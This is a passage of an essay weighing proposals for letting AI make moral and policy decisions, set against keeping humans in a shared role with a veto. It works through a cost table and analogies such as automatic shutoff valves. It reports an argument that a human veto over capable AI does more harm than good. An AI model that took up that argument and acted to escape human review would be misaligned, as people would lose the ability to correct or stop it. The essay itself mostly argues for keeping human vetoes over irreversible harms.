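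Someone would also have to decide whom to copy. Artists might have the richest inner lives, and old people have the most experience. A population of saints might not work well, since a society sometimes needs toughness. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree in time, so they would train an algorithm to choose the mixture of traits most likely to flourish. They describe the algorithm as more neutral than human experts. But people would still have to define flourishing, and Lavazza and Vilaça already make a moral choice when they suggest training the algorithm to favour traits such as non-violence.

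They would like to use similar algorithms before any emergency. Societies could let well-designed algorithms guide their decisions about dangers such as climate change, instead of altering people's brains. Requiring people to follow the guidance would be a form of handoff, but if people could ignore it, the weakness of will that Lavazza and Vilaça blame for inaction would remain a problem.

### Humans and AI deciding together

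Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar compromise, in which humans consult a wise AI but keep the final say. He accepts this until AIs are clearly better than people at making decisions, but says that after that, a human veto would do more harm than good.

That depends on how much harm a bad decision does. Suppose an AI makes 950 good recommendations and 50 bad ones, and people veto 10% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones.

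| | AI decides alone | Humans can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations carried out | 950 | 855 |
| Bad recommendations carried out | 50 | 20 |
| Total loss if a bad decision costs 1 and a missed good one costs 1 | 50 | 115 |
| Total loss if a bad decision costs 10 and a missed good one costs 1 | 500 | 295 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Bentham's Bulldog is right and the veto does harm. If a bad decision is more than about three times as bad as a missed good one, the veto is worth having. Even if people vetoed 10% of the recommendations at random, the veto would be worth having when a bad decision was more than 19 times as bad. This suggests giving humans a veto over decisions that could do enormous and irreversible harm, and letting the AI make the rest. But refusing to act can also be disastrous, and the veto would do harm in those cases.

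Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore an AI's most important advice. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. People readily correct the moral errors that are easy to give up, so those left for an AI to point out will tend to be the ones they are most attached to. If past societies could have consulted an AI, they might have given up their worst practices but would probably have kept many others. Bentham's Bulldog expects people today to be just as stubborn about wild animals and digital minds.

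This is the best argument against sharing decisions, and the modest effects of moral advice on behaviour support it. But people would also resist an AI's advice if the AI had made a terrible mistake. When nobody likes an AI's moral conclusion, people may not be able to tell from the outside whether it is a discovery or an error. Slow persuasion at least gives them time to find out.

The argument also creates a problem for handoff. If people won't follow an AI's advice about wild animals, they have little reason to put it in charge of those animals. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already leave the future to later generations, whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor despite some disagreements. But parents can't avoid leaving the world to their children, and a company's owners can usually dismiss its new chief executive.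 A deal that let humans keep the solar system would be easier to accept, though it would leave them in charge of every wild animal now alive.

The essay's remaining objection is that humans would slow decisions down. Chemical plants already deal with this problem by using automatic valves that shut off a leaking pipe within seconds, and the manager decides later whether to reopen it. AIs could likewise act at once in an emergency, within limits that people had set, and humans could review their actions afterward. This wouldn't work if an emergency required an immediate step that nobody could reverse. People would have to decide beforehand whether to allow such steps, and they might decide badly.

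Bentham's Bulldog concedes that human decisions have improved greatly over time but doubts that they will improve enough before people settle the long-term future. Moral improvement would help even if it never made anyone as wise as an AI, because the human partner only has to recognise good advice more often and be willing to act on it.
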